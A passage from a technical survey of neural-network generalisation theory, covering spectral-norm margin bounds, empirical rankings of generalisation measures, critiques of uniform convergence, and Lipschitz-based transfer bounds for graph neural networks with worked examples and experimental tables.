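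The second factor measures how far the weights are from the reference matrices. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the reference matrices can be zero. For a residual network, whose layers add a correction to their own input, Bartlett and colleagues recommend the identity matrix. They say the bound does not explicitly depend on the number of layers or neurons, except in the logarithm. But with zero references, b_i is never smaller than s_i, so the second factor is at least N^(3/2) for N layers, and a wide layer can make it much larger.

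### What depth does to the bound

A toy network with two input coordinates shows the effect of depth. The first layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, the next layer does the reverse, and so on, with ReLUs between the layers. The scalings in each pair of layers cancel, so a network with an even number of layers only replaces negative coordinates with zero, and its true Lipschitz constant is 1 at any even depth.

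Every layer has a spectral norm of 2 and b_i = 2.5, so R is 2^N × 1.25 × N^(3/2). Bartlett and colleagues also give a version of the theorem with explicit constants, which applies when the limits on the norms are set before training. Its main term is 72·ln(2w)·ln(m)·‖X‖·R/(γ·m). The table uses 10,000 inputs of length 1 and γ = 0.5.

| Layers | True constant | Product of spectral norms | Spectral complexity R | Main term of the bound |
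|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 260 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 160 | 2,900 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 40,500 | 744,000 |

All three bounds are far above 1 and therefore vacuous. Even the two-layer network, with four non-zero weights, would need roughly 600 billion examples to bring the main term down to 0.1. Less extreme spectral norms also compound with depth, and fifty layers with a norm of 1.1 each have a product of about 117.

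### The covering argument

The proof first replaces the error with the ramp loss, which equals 1 for margins of zero or less, 0 for margins of γ or more, and falls linearly in between. Its average is at least the error rate and, on the training set, at most the share of examples with margin at most γ. As a function of the scores, the ramp loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/γ, because the margin changes at most twice as fast as the scores and the loss changes at most 1/γ times as fast as the margin. The standard generalisation bound then applies, and the remaining step is to estimate the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses.

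Bartlett and colleagues do this by replacing the infinite family of networks with a finite list, called a cover. For every network in the family, some entry on the list has outputs within ε of the network's on the training inputs. The proof has to show that a fairly short list is enough.

Up to scale, a layer's weight matrix is a weighted average of matrices that have a single non-zero entry. If we draw k of these at random, using the averaging weights as probabilities, and average them, the expected squared error falls like 1/k. About b²‖X‖²/ε² draws are enough to reach accuracy ε on inputs of total size ‖X‖. There are at most 2w² such matrices, counting both signs, so the list of possible averages needs at most (2w²)^k entries. The logarithm of the list's size therefore depends on the number of weights only through the factor log(2w²).

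Layer i receives the outputs of the earlier layers, which may be larger than the original inputs by the product of the earlier layers' constants. An error at layer i can also grow by the product of the later layers' constants before reaching the output, so the approximation at layer i must be finer by that factor. Together, these two products include the spectral norm of every layer except layer i, which is why R contains the ratio b_i/s_i. The exponents 2/3 and 3/2 come from dividing the permitted error among the layers to keep the list short. The logarithm of the list's length for the whole network is then at most ‖X‖²·R²·ln(2w²)/ε².

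How well the best of K functions can match random coin tosses grows only like √(ln K). Summing this effect over finer and finer lists of functions gives a Rademacher complexity of about ‖X‖·R/(γ·m), ignoring logarithmic factors. The last step extends the bound to all values of γ and the norms at once, so it holds for whatever network training produces.

Bartlett and colleagues also prove a lower bound: for ReLU networks with one output, the Rademacher complexity of all networks whose product of spectral norms is at most r grows at least in proportion to r. A Rademacher complexity argument that restricts networks only through this product therefore cannot avoid depending on it. A better bound has to use more information about the trained network or the data. The second factor of R has no matching lower bound.

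### AlexNet with true and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues tested whether the spectral complexity separates learning from memorising. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random ones. They used plain gradient descent without regularisation, and throughout training they tracked the excess risk (test error minus training error) and the product of spectral norms.

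The product and the excess risk were closely correlated, and both were larger with random labels. However, the product kept growing after the excess risk had levelled off. Dividing the product by the margins removed this growth.

The raw margins at the end of training looked much the same for true and random labels. After division by R·‖X‖/m, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. The normalised margins also ordered the datasets sensibly. Handwritten digits, on which many methods reach about 1 per cent error, had far larger margins than CIFAR-10, but when both datasets had random labels, the digits had smaller margins. CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and a high test error, had margins about as small as CIFAR-10 with random labels. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, hardly changed the margins.

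This is evidence that the quantity varies with the difficulty of the task, which a parameter count cannot do. It does not show that the bound is small, because Bartlett and colleagues rescaled the curves so that the two for random labels met, and compared shapes instead of reporting the bound's value. They also used essentially one architecture, so the experiments do not show whether the bound can predict which of two networks trained on the same data will do better.

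### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They warn that random labels change the dataset artificially and can produce misleading correlations, so they instead varied seven training choices, such as depth, width, batch size and learning rate, with three settings each. This gave 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, and repetitions and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000. They trained all networks to the same training loss and discarded the few that did not reach it.

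For each of more than 40 measures, they tested whether networks with a higher value had a larger gap between test and training error. They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the measure ranks all pairs of networks correctly, −1 if it ranks all of them backwards, and 0 if it does no better than chance. The last column compares networks that differ only in depth.

| Measure | τ over all networks | τ when only depth changes |
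|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound, similar to Bartlett and colleagues' | −0.537 | −0.908 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.909 |
| 1 / margin | 0.124 | 0.758 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.934 |
| Sharpness, scaled by weight size | 0.484 | 0.824 |
| True gap plus a little noise, for comparison | 0.714 | 0.717 |

The path norm is the sum, over all paths from an input to an output, of the product of the squared weights on the path. Sharpness reflects how small a change to the weights can raise the training error to 10 per cent.

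The spectral bound ranked the networks backwards for all seven choices. The ranking was worst for depth, and the toy network suggests why. The product of spectral norms tends to grow with every layer, but the deeper networks in this collection had smaller gaps. Using zero instead of the initial weights as the reference helped, but τ stayed negative. The bound's value does carry information about the gap, since it scored highest of all the measures on a test that ignores the direction of the relationship. Most of that information came from depth.

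Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that these averages can hide failures. They compared pairs of settings that differ in a single choice, and asked how often each of 24 measures predicted the direction of the change in the gap. Across 1.6 million comparisons, every measure had at least one pair of settings where it was wrong for every random seed. Path norm and some sharpness measures did well on average, and spectral measures did poorly. Most measures did well when the amount of training data changed, but nearly all did poorly when depth changed. Their predictions for width were hard to judge because only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference larger than noise.

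A bound can rank networks badly and still be true. A main term of 744,000 is a correct upper limit on an error rate, since no error rate exceeds 1. The rankings matter for the claim that a small constant makes a network do well. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with support vector machines, linear classifiers that maximise the geometric margin. The length of the learned weight vector gives a valid bound on the risk, but lengthening the vector after training changes no prediction. The short vector results from easy data and a particular training method, and shortening vectors by other means need not lower the risk.

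Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found a weakness in the path norm, the best of the norm-based measures. They trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on pictures of clothing. The path norm was around 100,000 with one common optimiser, around 0.1 with another, Adam, at the same learning rate, and above 100,000 again when they lowered Adam's learning rate. The test error barely changed. They also show that in networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between layers, one can inflate the weights during training without changing the function at any step, so a measure that depends on raw weight size grows while the network behaves the same.

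### Bounds that grow with more data

More training data should tighten a bound. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested this by training five-layer networks on handwritten digits, one example at a time, until 99 per cent of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell like m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training examples, so ten times as much data cut it by a factor of about 2.7. But the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to m, so the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, and a related one, grew at least as fast as m^0.68, or nearly fivefold for ten times the data. The bounds scaled better with m when the batches were larger.

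Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to the method of proof. The covering argument uses uniform convergence, which bounds the gap between training error and risk for all networks in a family at once. They construct cases where every such bound must fail, even if the family contains only the classifiers that training produces.

In the simplest case, each input has a few coordinates that determine the label and many more that contain random noise. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent learns the right weights for the coordinates that determine the label. Its weights on the noise coordinates are the sum of the noise in the training examples, with each example's noise added or subtracted according to its label. The noise in a new example is almost unrelated to this sum, so the classifier nearly always labels the example correctly.

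Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set, while keeping the labels, gives a set that is exactly as likely to occur as the original, but the classifier gets every example in it wrong. A uniform bound has to hold for typical samples and for all classifiers learned from typical samples, so it has to allow for a test error near 0 together with a sample error of 1, and can never fall much below 1.

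A similar construction worked for a two-layer ReLU network trained to distinguish points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Moving each training point to the other sphere and flipping its label produced a set that the network misclassified completely, although its test error was small and falling. The result covers only two-sided bounds on the generalisation gap, and Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

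### Replies, and bounds with local constants

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that the learned classifier may lie outside any family with a tight uniform bound. They propose using uniform convergence to bound the risk of a related classifier, for example one with the noise removed, and then bounding the difference between the two classifiers' risks. They apply this approach to classifiers that fit their training data perfectly. Uniform convergence then remains useful, but each problem requires finding a suitable related classifier.

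Another reply is that bounds are diagnostic tools and that better versions will repair the defects. Bartlett and colleagues had asked whether an average over the data could replace the worst-case constants of the activation functions. Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024), in *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity*, average over the data for the network as a whole. Their bound depends on the mean squared size of the Jacobian over the data, divided by the margin, so a few steep regions far from the data do not dominate it. However, it holds for a broad family of data distributions, not for all of them. They tested it on an 18-layer residual network with true and random labels, a type of comparison that Jiang and colleagues consider weak evidence.

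*The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a bound that uses only local Lipschitz constants of the loss in small regions around the training examples. The bound applies to one trained model and one sample, not to a family of models, and it holds even if the loss has no finite global Lipschitz constant. It also gives a reason why normalisation layers help, since they can make a model's Lipschitz constant much smaller. Using the bound in practice requires an upper limit on the local constant in each region, which sampled slopes cannot provide.

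For two-layer networks, *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the norms of the weights with a path norm of their change since the start of training. In earlier tests, the plain distance from the starting weights tended to rank the networks of Jiang and colleagues in the wrong order (τ = −0.263), and it grew with the sample size in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments. The new measure therefore needs the same tests before one can call it an improvement. Zhang and Louis recommend such checks for every new measure, including under changes of optimiser, learning rate and dataset. They found that a bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training data tracked the difficulty of datasets well, but it cannot explain why one training method beats another because it ignores how the network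 was trained.

*Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) splits the network into f and g at a chosen layer and uses C_g, the Lipschitz constant of only the layers after it. The bound also includes the Lipschitz constant of the best possible predictor from the same features. If a tiny change in the features separates two classes, this second constant is large, and training g to be smoother does not reduce it.

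## Graph networks and the matching distance

The networks in the last two sections take vectors as inputs, and the distance between two vectors is easy to compute. A graph is a set of nodes, in no fixed order, with edges between them, so the distance between two graphs is harder to define. You et al. needed such a distance to extend the Wasserstein transfer bound to graph neural networks. *Graph Domain Adaptation* (2024), a survey of the field, lists their result as the first general bound for transfer between graph domains.

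A typical use is in biology, where laboratories have mapped many of the interactions between human proteins but far fewer in other species. Researchers would therefore like to train a network on the human interaction graph and apply it to mouse or yeast.

### The bound and its sample-size term

Written out in full for N_S labelled source graphs, the transfer bound of You and colleagues holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

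target risk ≤ source training error + √( (4d/N_S)·ln(e·N_S/d) + (1/N_S)·ln(1/δ) ) + 2·C_f·C_g·W1 + ω.

C_f and W1 use the same distance between graphs. The square root is the sample-size term, where d is the pseudo-dimension of the family of models. The pseudo-dimension measures how flexible the family is. It is the largest number of inputs that can each be given a fixed threshold so that the models produce every possible pattern of scores above and below the thresholds.

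With d = 1,000, N_S = 100,000 and δ at 5 per cent, the sample-size term is 0.47. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 3,700 source graphs per unit of d. Like the counts that Bartlett and colleagues wanted to avoid, d does not depend on what the network has learned.

The term also assumes that the source graphs are independent. When the task is to label the nodes of one large network, each "graph" is a node together with its neighbourhood. Neighbourhoods of nearby nodes overlap, so the assumption fails.

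You et al. prove a second version for the case where the source and target labels follow different rules and a few target examples have labels. Here ω measures how much the two rules disagree. The proof requires both labelling rules to have a Lipschitz constant of at most C_f·C_g, so this version stops applying if training lowers C_f·C_g below the constant of either rule.

### A distance that ignores node order

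Two matrices describe a graph with N nodes. The feature matrix X has one row of numbers per node. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise. The Frobenius norm of a matrix, written ‖·‖_F, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The matching distance between two graphs is

η(G₁, G₂) = min over P of ( ‖X₁ − PX₂‖_F + ‖A₁ − PA₂Pᵀ‖_F ),

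where P runs over all ways of renumbering the nodes of G₂. If one graph has fewer nodes, isolated nodes fill it up to the same size.

Three nodes in a row, joined by two edges, have different adjacency matrices depending on whether the middle node is numbered 1 or 2. The two matrices differ by 2 in Frobenius norm, but the matching distance is 0 because it uses the best renumbering. The matching distance is therefore a pseudometric, meaning that it can be zero between two different objects, here two numberings of one graph. Adding the missing edge turns the row into a triangle and changes two entries of the adjacency matrix, so with equal node features the distance between row and triangle is √2, about 1.41.

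Finding the minimum over node numberings takes the most computation. Ten nodes have 3.6 million numberings, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Faster methods skip many of them, but You and colleagues state that exact matching takes time exponential in the number of nodes. C_f also requires the largest ratio over all pairs of graphs, so it can't be computed from its definition. Some other authors replace the matching distance with one that is quick to compute. You and colleagues keep it and bound the numerator of the ratio, ‖f(G₁) − f(G₂)‖, by a multiple of the matching distance, so the distance cancels.

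### Graph filters and their frequency response

Their main theory covers a feature extractor with one layer:

f(G) = r( σ( S(A)·X·W ) ).

W is a matrix of learned weights, σ is an activation function whose slope never exceeds 1, and r is a readout that turns the rows for all nodes into one vector by taking their sum, mean or maximum. S(A) is the graph filter, a polynomial s₀I + s₁A + s₂A² + … in the adjacency matrix. Multiplying X by A replaces each node's features with the sum of its neighbours' features, and multiplying by A² brings in features from the neighbours' neighbours.

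The adjacency matrix A has N eigenvectors, which it only scales, and the scaling factors are its eigenvalues λ. The filter S(A) has the same eigenvectors and scales each by S(λ). The function S(λ) is called the filter's frequency response because the eigenvalues play the role of frequencies. Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019), in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, point out that the coefficients s₀, s₁ and so on completely determine this function. The graph only determines the values of λ at which it is evaluated.

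Two properties of the curve enter C_f:

- **Spectral smoothness** is the Lipschitz constant of S, written C_λ. It is the steepest slope of the curve, so despite the name a large value means a less smooth filter.
- **Maximum frequency response** is the greatest height of the curve, |S(λ*)|, where λ* is the eigenvalue at which |S(λ)| is largest.

The height of a filter's frequency response curve determines its sensitivity to node features. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Probabilistic Lipschitz Constraints* (2021) shows that, on a fixed graph, a filter's Lipschitz constant for changes in the features exactly equals its maximum frequency response. The curve's slope determines sensitivity to edges, because changing edges shifts the graph's eigenvalues, which are the points where the curve is evaluated.

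Gama and colleagues show that a linear filter cannot both resist edge changes and distinguish nearby large eigenvalues, because the first needs a flat curve and the second a steep one. In the transfer bound, a flat curve's inability to distinguish these eigenvalues appears in ω.

### Lemma 1, step by step

Let A₂′ and X₂′ be the matrices of G₂ after the best renumbering. Let a = ‖A₁ − A₂′‖_F be the edge distance and x = ‖X₁ − X₂′‖_F the feature distance, so the matching distance is a + x. The proof bounds ‖f(G₁) − f(G₂)‖ in six steps.

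1. The readout treats all nodes alike, so renumbering G₂ does not change f(G₂). The proof can therefore use A₂′ and X₂′ without anyone having to find the best renumbering. It only has to exist.
2. The activation function and the readout do not increase distances, so the difference is at most ‖S(A₁)X₁W − S(A₂′)X₂′W‖_F.
3. Subtracting and adding S(A₂′)X₁W splits this into an edge part, (S(A₁) − S(A₂′))·X₁W, and a feature part, S(A₂′)·(X₁ − X₂′)·W.
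4. The Frobenius norm of a product is at most the Frobenius norm of one factor times the spectral norms of the others.
5. By assumption, X₁ and W have spectral norms of at most 1. The spectral norm of S(A₂′) is the largest |S(λ)| over the eigenvalues of G₂. The feature part is therefore at most |S(λ*)|·x.
6. For the edge part, You and colleagues borrow a theorem of Gama and colleagues, which gives at most C_λ·(1 + τ√N)·a plus a remainder proportional to a². The number τ measures how far the eigenvectors of the two graphs point in different directions.

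The constant follows by algebra. Let K₁ be the largest value of 1 + τ√N, let K₂ be the multiplier of the remainder, and suppose that a never exceeds some limit ε. Then a² is at most ε·a, and

‖f(G₁) − f(G₂)‖ ≤ (C_λ·K₁ + ε·K₂)·a + |S(λ*)|·x.

The right side is at most the larger of the two coefficients times a + x. Dividing by a + x, the matching distance, leaves

C_f = max{ C_λ·K₁ + ε·K₂, |S(λ*)| }.

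You and colleagues write an equals sign, but the argument proves only that the constant is no larger than this.

### What propagation does to the two properties

The filter S(λ) = λᵏ averages over neighbours k times in a row. Many graph networks first rescale the adjacency matrix so that all its eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1. On that interval |λᵏ| is at most 1 for every k, but the slope of λᵏ at λ = 1 is k.

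A graph with one node and a self-loop shows the effect. If the node has feature 1 and the loop's weight drops from 1 to 0.9, the matching distance between the two versions is 0.1, and the output falls from 1 to 0.9ᵏ.

| k | Maximum response | Steepest slope | Output at weight 0.9 | Output change ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.81 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.59 | 4.1 |
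| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.35 | 6.5 |

The last column approaches k as the change in weight shrinks. A penalty on the maximum response alone would not distinguish these filters, although the last is ten times as sensitive to edges as the first. The constant filter S(λ) = 3 has slope 0, so its output does not depend on the edges, but it triples every change in the node features.

### Where the lemma is too strong and too weak

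Of the three readouts, step 2 fails only for the sum. Take a graph of N nodes with no edges, give every node the feature 1/√N, and compare it with the same graph with all features at 0. The feature distance is 1, and with the filter S = 1, the formula gives C_f = 1. Mean and maximum readouts both change by 1/√N, which is within the limit. But a sum readout changes by √N, which is 10 for a graph of 100 nodes. The formula therefore needs an extra factor of √N for sums, which You and colleagues used in their experiments.

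Step 6 errs in the other direction. Gama et al. measure distances between matrices with the spectral norm, and their τ compares the eigenvectors of the original graph with those of the change. This τ is at most 8, so K₁ is at most about 92 for 128 nodes. You et al. compare the eigenvectors of the two graphs and use the Frobenius norm, so their τ can grow with N, and their K₁ can reach about 6,300 for 128 nodes. The theorem is also an approximation for small changes, but two domains may have very different edges, in which case ε·K₂ is large.

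With the Frobenius norm, however, neither K₁ nor ε is necessary. Let A₁ have eigenvectors uᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, and let A₂′ have eigenvectors vⱼ with eigenvalues μⱼ. Written in these two sets of directions, the matrix A₁ − A₂′ has entries (λᵢ − μⱼ)·(uᵢ·vⱼ), and S(A₁) − S(A₂′) has entries (S(λᵢ) − S(μⱼ))·(uᵢ·vⱼ). Each entry of the filter difference is at most C_λ times the corresponding entry of the edge difference. Changing directions in this way preserves the Frobenius norm, so the edge part is at most C_λ·a, with no size factor and no remainder. For mean and maximum readouts this gives

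C_f ≤ max{ C_λ, |S(λ*)| },

and the single node with a loop shows that filters λᵏ come arbitrarily close to it.

The formula also covers only one layer. An appendix by You and colleagues treats two layers, where the second uses the same edges but receives features that the first has already disturbed. If layer l has edge coefficient sₗ and maximum response mₗ, the result is max{ s₂ + m₂·s₁, m₂·m₁ }. Two layers that each use the filter λ, with K₁ = 1 and no remainder, give 2, the same as one layer with λ². The bound in Gama and colleagues' theorem for deep networks contains the factor L·F^(L−1), where L is the number of layers and F is the number of features per layer. For three layers with 64 features, this factor is about 12,000, and Gama and colleagues call the bound quite loose.

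### Two penalties on proxies

You and colleagues start from the training method of Shen and colleagues, with a domain critic that draws source and target features together, and add one of two penalties. Let x̃ᵢ be the component of the node features along the i-th eigenvector of the graph, and let z̃ᵢ be the corresponding component of the network's output. With a threshold γ, the penalties are

MFRReg = sum of max(0, |z̃ᵢ| − γ·|x̃ᵢ|),

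SSReg = sum of max(0, |z̃ᵢ₊₁ − z̃ᵢ| − γ·|λᵢ₊₁x̃ᵢ₊₁ − λᵢx̃ᵢ|).

MFRReg penalises the network when it amplifies a component by more than γ, and SSReg penalises it when its output changes too much between neighbouring eigenvalues. A search on held-out source data selects γ from five values between 0.1 and 1,000, and the penalty weight from four values.

Both penalties are proxies for C_f, which training never computes. They are calculated from the output of the whole network, weights and activations included, on the graphs in the current batch. SSReg is the looser proxy. If neighbouring eigenvalues 0.5 and 1 have input components 1 and 0.5, the flat filter S = 1 incurs a penalty of 0.5 for any γ, although its slope is zero, while the filter S(λ) = λ, with slope 1, incurs none. SSReg also depends on the signs of the eigenvectors, which are arbitrary. If the software returns the second eigenvector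 with the opposite sign, the flat filter's penalty at γ = 10 drops from 0.5 to zero.

The penalties require computing the eigenvectors of each batch, and the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of nodes. The computation took 0.01 seconds for a batch of 128 nodes and 3.63 seconds for 2,048. With batches of 128, the penalties added at most 3 seconds to a training epoch of 65 seconds.

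You et al. also propose a rule for choosing between SSReg and MFRReg. In node transfer, the node features carry the information about the labels, and the edges are noisy or differ between domains. SSReg should help here because it makes the network less sensitive to edges while preserving its sensitivity to features. In link transfer, the edges carry the information, and MFRReg should help.

### Protein interactions across species

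In the first test, You and colleagues trained networks on human proteins and applied them to four other species. Each node is a protein, with its amino-acid sequence as the feature, and the edges are interactions that software predicts from genome comparisons. The task is to predict interactions found in experiments. The researchers expected physical interactions to depend mostly on the sequences, which makes them a case of node transfer. They expected co-expression, where two genes are active together, to depend mostly on the edges.

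They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true interaction scores higher than a randomly chosen non-interaction. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50 per cent. They also report the AUPRC, which reflects how many of the top-scoring pairs are real. Random guessing gives an AUPRC of about 5 per cent, because 5 per cent of the test pairs interact. The table shows averages over the four species.

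| Method | Co-expression, AUROC (AUPRC) | Physical, AUROC (AUPRC) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 71.52 (18.65) | 78.63 (30.91) |
| Domain critic | 71.70 (18.82) | 78.80 (33.55) |
| Domain critic + SSReg | 71.14 (19.30) | 79.43 (35.49) |
| Domain critic + MFRReg | 72.68 (20.90) | 78.81 (32.38) |

The predicted penalty performed better in both tasks, but its AUROC gains over the critic alone are small, at 0.98 points for co-expression and 0.63 for physical interactions. Each experiment had three runs, and the next table compares the gain for each species with the larger of the two standard deviations.

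| Species | Co-expression: gain from MFRReg | Standard deviation | Physical: gain from SSReg | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.25 | 2.54 | 1.02 | 1.38 |
| Zebrafish | 1.59 | 1.27 | 0.81 | 3.08 |
| Fruit fly | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| Yeast | 1.31 | 2.62 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Only two of the eight gains exceed the spread between runs, but all eight are positive, which is better evidence than any single gain.

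With 0.1 per cent of the target interactions labelled, the advantage mostly disappeared. For co-expression, MFRReg lowered the average AUROC from 73.81 to 72.98, though the AUPRC rose from 20.19 to 21.65. For physical interactions, SSReg raised the AUROC from 79.71 to 80.07 and left the AUPRC unchanged.

The formula for C_f, as You and colleagues state it, does not easily explain why MFRReg works. K₁ is at least 1 and usually much larger, so unless the filter is nearly flat, the edge coefficient C_λ·K₁ + ε·K₂ is the larger coefficient, and lowering the maximum response does not change C_f. Without K₁ and ε, the maximum response would determine C_f more often. Lowering it also limits the slope indirectly, since a polynomial of degree k that stays within ±M between −1 and 1 cannot be steeper than k²·M there. Alternatively, the penalty may help for reasons unrelated to C_f. Measuring C_λ and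 |S(λ*)| before and after training would help to decide between these explanations, but the published results do not include these measurements.

### Citation networks

The second test was to classify research papers into six topics, with citations as the graph edges. One graph comes from the ACM digital library and the other from the DBLP database, and they cover different years. Papers tend to cite papers on the same topic, so You and colleagues predicted that MFRReg would do better. UDAGCN, in the last two rows, is an earlier adaptation method.

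| Method | ACM to DBLP, accuracy | DBLP to ACM, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Domain critic | 89.08 ± 0.10 | 75.82 ± 0.05 |
| Domain critic + SSReg | 90.90 ± 0.08 | 76.15 ± 0.06 |
| Domain critic + MFRReg | 91.65 ± 0.06 | 76.26 ± 0.05 |
| UDAGCN, rerun | 80.08 ± 0.88 | 75.55 ± 0.31 |
| UDAGCN, as first published | 73.41 | 76.17 |

MFRReg's gains of 2.57 and 0.44 points are many times the standard deviation over ten runs, so chance variation between runs does not explain them. But those runs all repeat one setup, so the standard deviation does not include differences between setups. The two figures for UDAGCN differ by 6.67 points on the transfer from ACM to DBLP, and on the transfer from DBLP to ACM, UDAGCN's published figure is only 0.09 points below MFRReg's.

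On a larger citation benchmark, ogbn-arxiv, MFRReg improved on the critic by 0.26, 0.23 and 0.10 points with 1, 10 and 100 per cent of the training labels. All three gains are within one standard deviation.

### More propagation on the target graph

Later work reused the bound to justify other designs. The most direct successor is *Rethinking Propagation for Unsupervised Graph Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2024). It divides a graph layer into propagation, which multiplies by the rescaled adjacency matrix, and transformation, which applies weights and an activation function. In its tests, extra propagation steps improved transfer and extra transformations harmed it.

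The effect also depended on which graph had propagation. On transfer from DBLP to ACM, macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives every class equal weight, was 57.43 with no propagation, 55.68 with propagation on the source only, 72.41 on both graphs and 75.43 on the target only. Their network, A2GNN, therefore computes source features as σ(XW) and target features as σ(AᵏXW), with the same weights W.

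They extend the formula for C_f to several layers and argue that this design makes it smaller. The argument has several gaps:

- It states that the maximum response falls as k rises. The largest eigenvalue of the rescaled adjacency matrix is exactly 1, and 1ᵏ is still 1.
- It keeps the slope C_λ fixed while k changes, but the slope of λᵏ grows with k.
- It states that removing the source edges always brings the source closer to the target. If the two graphs are identical, their edge distance is already zero, and removing one graph's edges increases it.
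- The bound concerns a single feature extractor, and A2GNN has one for each domain. The same graph can get different features in the two domains, at a matching distance of zero, so no finite constant covers both.

The claim that transformations do not affect C_f also depends on the assumption that W has a spectral norm of at most 1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no theory shows that more layers tighten the bound.

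Liu and colleagues still got good results with A2GNN. Its accuracy averaged 78.3 per cent over six transfers among three citation networks, against 75.7 for the method of You and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues tuned and ran themselves. On two networks of video-game streamers, the method of You and colleagues had a lower macro-F1 than a plain graph network without adaptation, at 50.30 against 54.55 in one direction and 46.13 against 51.04 in the other.

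Propagation raises the worst-case sensitivity to edges, yet in these experiments it improved accuracy up to a point, so smaller constants do not always mean better transfer. A possible reason is that λᵏ is steep only near the ends of the interval. Elsewhere it shrinks the signal, so that at k = 20 a component with eigenvalue 0.9 keeps 12 per cent of its size. The network then responds less to most changes but more to a few, and C_f reflects only those few.

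Too much propagation leaves only the components with eigenvalues near ±1, which makes the nodes hard to tell apart (over-smoothing). Accuracy on transfer from DBLP to a third network, Citationv1, peaked between 5 and 15 steps and then declined, but from DBLP to ACM it kept rising.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothness Really Matters*, criticise A2GNN for this risk and penalise differences between neighbouring target nodes instead. Their bound replaces C_f with the average, over the graph, of the largest change in output between a node and nearby nodes, so a few unusual graphs cannot dominate. It also replaces W1 with twice the total variation distance. The total variation distance is 1 when two distributions do not overlap, so for such domains the bound is at least 2, which is uninformative if errors lie between 0 and 1.

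### Filters with coefficients that limit the response

*SA-GDA* (2024) restates Lemma 1 for the graph Laplacian, the matrix of node degrees minus the adjacency matrix. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Graph Spectral Domain Adaptation*, change the filter itself. Their method, DGSDA, builds the frequency response from Bernstein polynomials. With t between 0 and 1 standing for the eigenvalue, the response of order J is

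h(t) = sum over k from 0 to J of θₖ · (J choose k) · tᵏ · (1 − t)^(J−k),

where θ₀ to θ_J are learned coefficients. The source and target graphs each have their own set, and the training loss pulls the two sets together and keeps all coefficients small. Computing the filter needs no eigenvectors.

For every t, the weights on the coefficients are non-negative and sum to 1, so the response is a weighted average of the coefficients and cannot exceed the largest of them in absolute value. Keeping the coefficients small lowers a true upper bound on |S(λ*)|, which MFRReg does not do.

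Yang and colleagues argue less convincingly that the unknown ideal filter determines C_λ, so that only the maximum response needs a penalty. If the coefficients are samples of a fixed function, the polynomial is never steeper than that function. But training chooses the coefficients, and the slope in t can be as large as J times the biggest gap between neighbouring ones. If J = 10 and the biggest gap is between 0.2 and 0.7, that limit is 5. A penalty on these gaps would control the slope directly.

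They tested DGSDA on the same six citation transfers, with five runs each. Its average accuracy was 78.6 per cent, against 76.9 for A2GNN in their own rerun and 70.2 for a plain graph network. Liu and colleagues had reported an average of 78.3 for A2GNN, which reduces DGSDA's lead from 1.7 points to about 0.2. DGSDA's largest gains came on a pair of blogging networks, where it reached 65.64 and 63.99 per cent, against 48.19 and 45.18 for the best competitors. The comparison does not include the method of You and colleagues. The experiments add the whole coefficient loss at once, so they do not separate the effect of keeping the coefficients small from that of making the two filters alike.

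## Graph networks, the tree mover's distance and graph limits

The matching distance has two drawbacks as a basis for transfer bounds. Computing it exactly takes exponential time, and the Lipschitz constant of a network that sums over its nodes can grow with the size of the graph. *Tree Mover's Distance* (Chuang and Jegelka, 2022) avoids both problems by defining a distance based on the paths along which a graph network passes features between nodes.

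### Computation trees and blank trees

In each layer of a graph network, every node combines its own features with those of its neighbours. After L layers, a node's features depend on everything within L steps, and a computation tree lists those dependencies. The root is the node itself, its children are its neighbours, their children are all of their own neighbours, and so on for L + 1 levels. The same node can appear many times. For example, if a graph consists of a single edge joining nodes a and b, the three-level tree of a is the chain a, b, a.

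The distance between two trees compares their roots and then pairs up the subtrees below them. If the roots have features x and x′, it is

TD = ‖x − x′‖ + w·(least total cost of pairing the subtrees of one root with those of the other).

The distance between each pair is again a tree distance, so the calculation repeats level by level until only single nodes remain, where the second term drops out. The weight w depends on the depth of the trees at each level.

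One root may have more subtrees than the other, so Chuang and Jegelka pad the shorter list with blank trees, each a single node whose features are all zero. Each leftover subtree is then matched to a blank tree and contributes the distance between them, which they call the subtree's norm.

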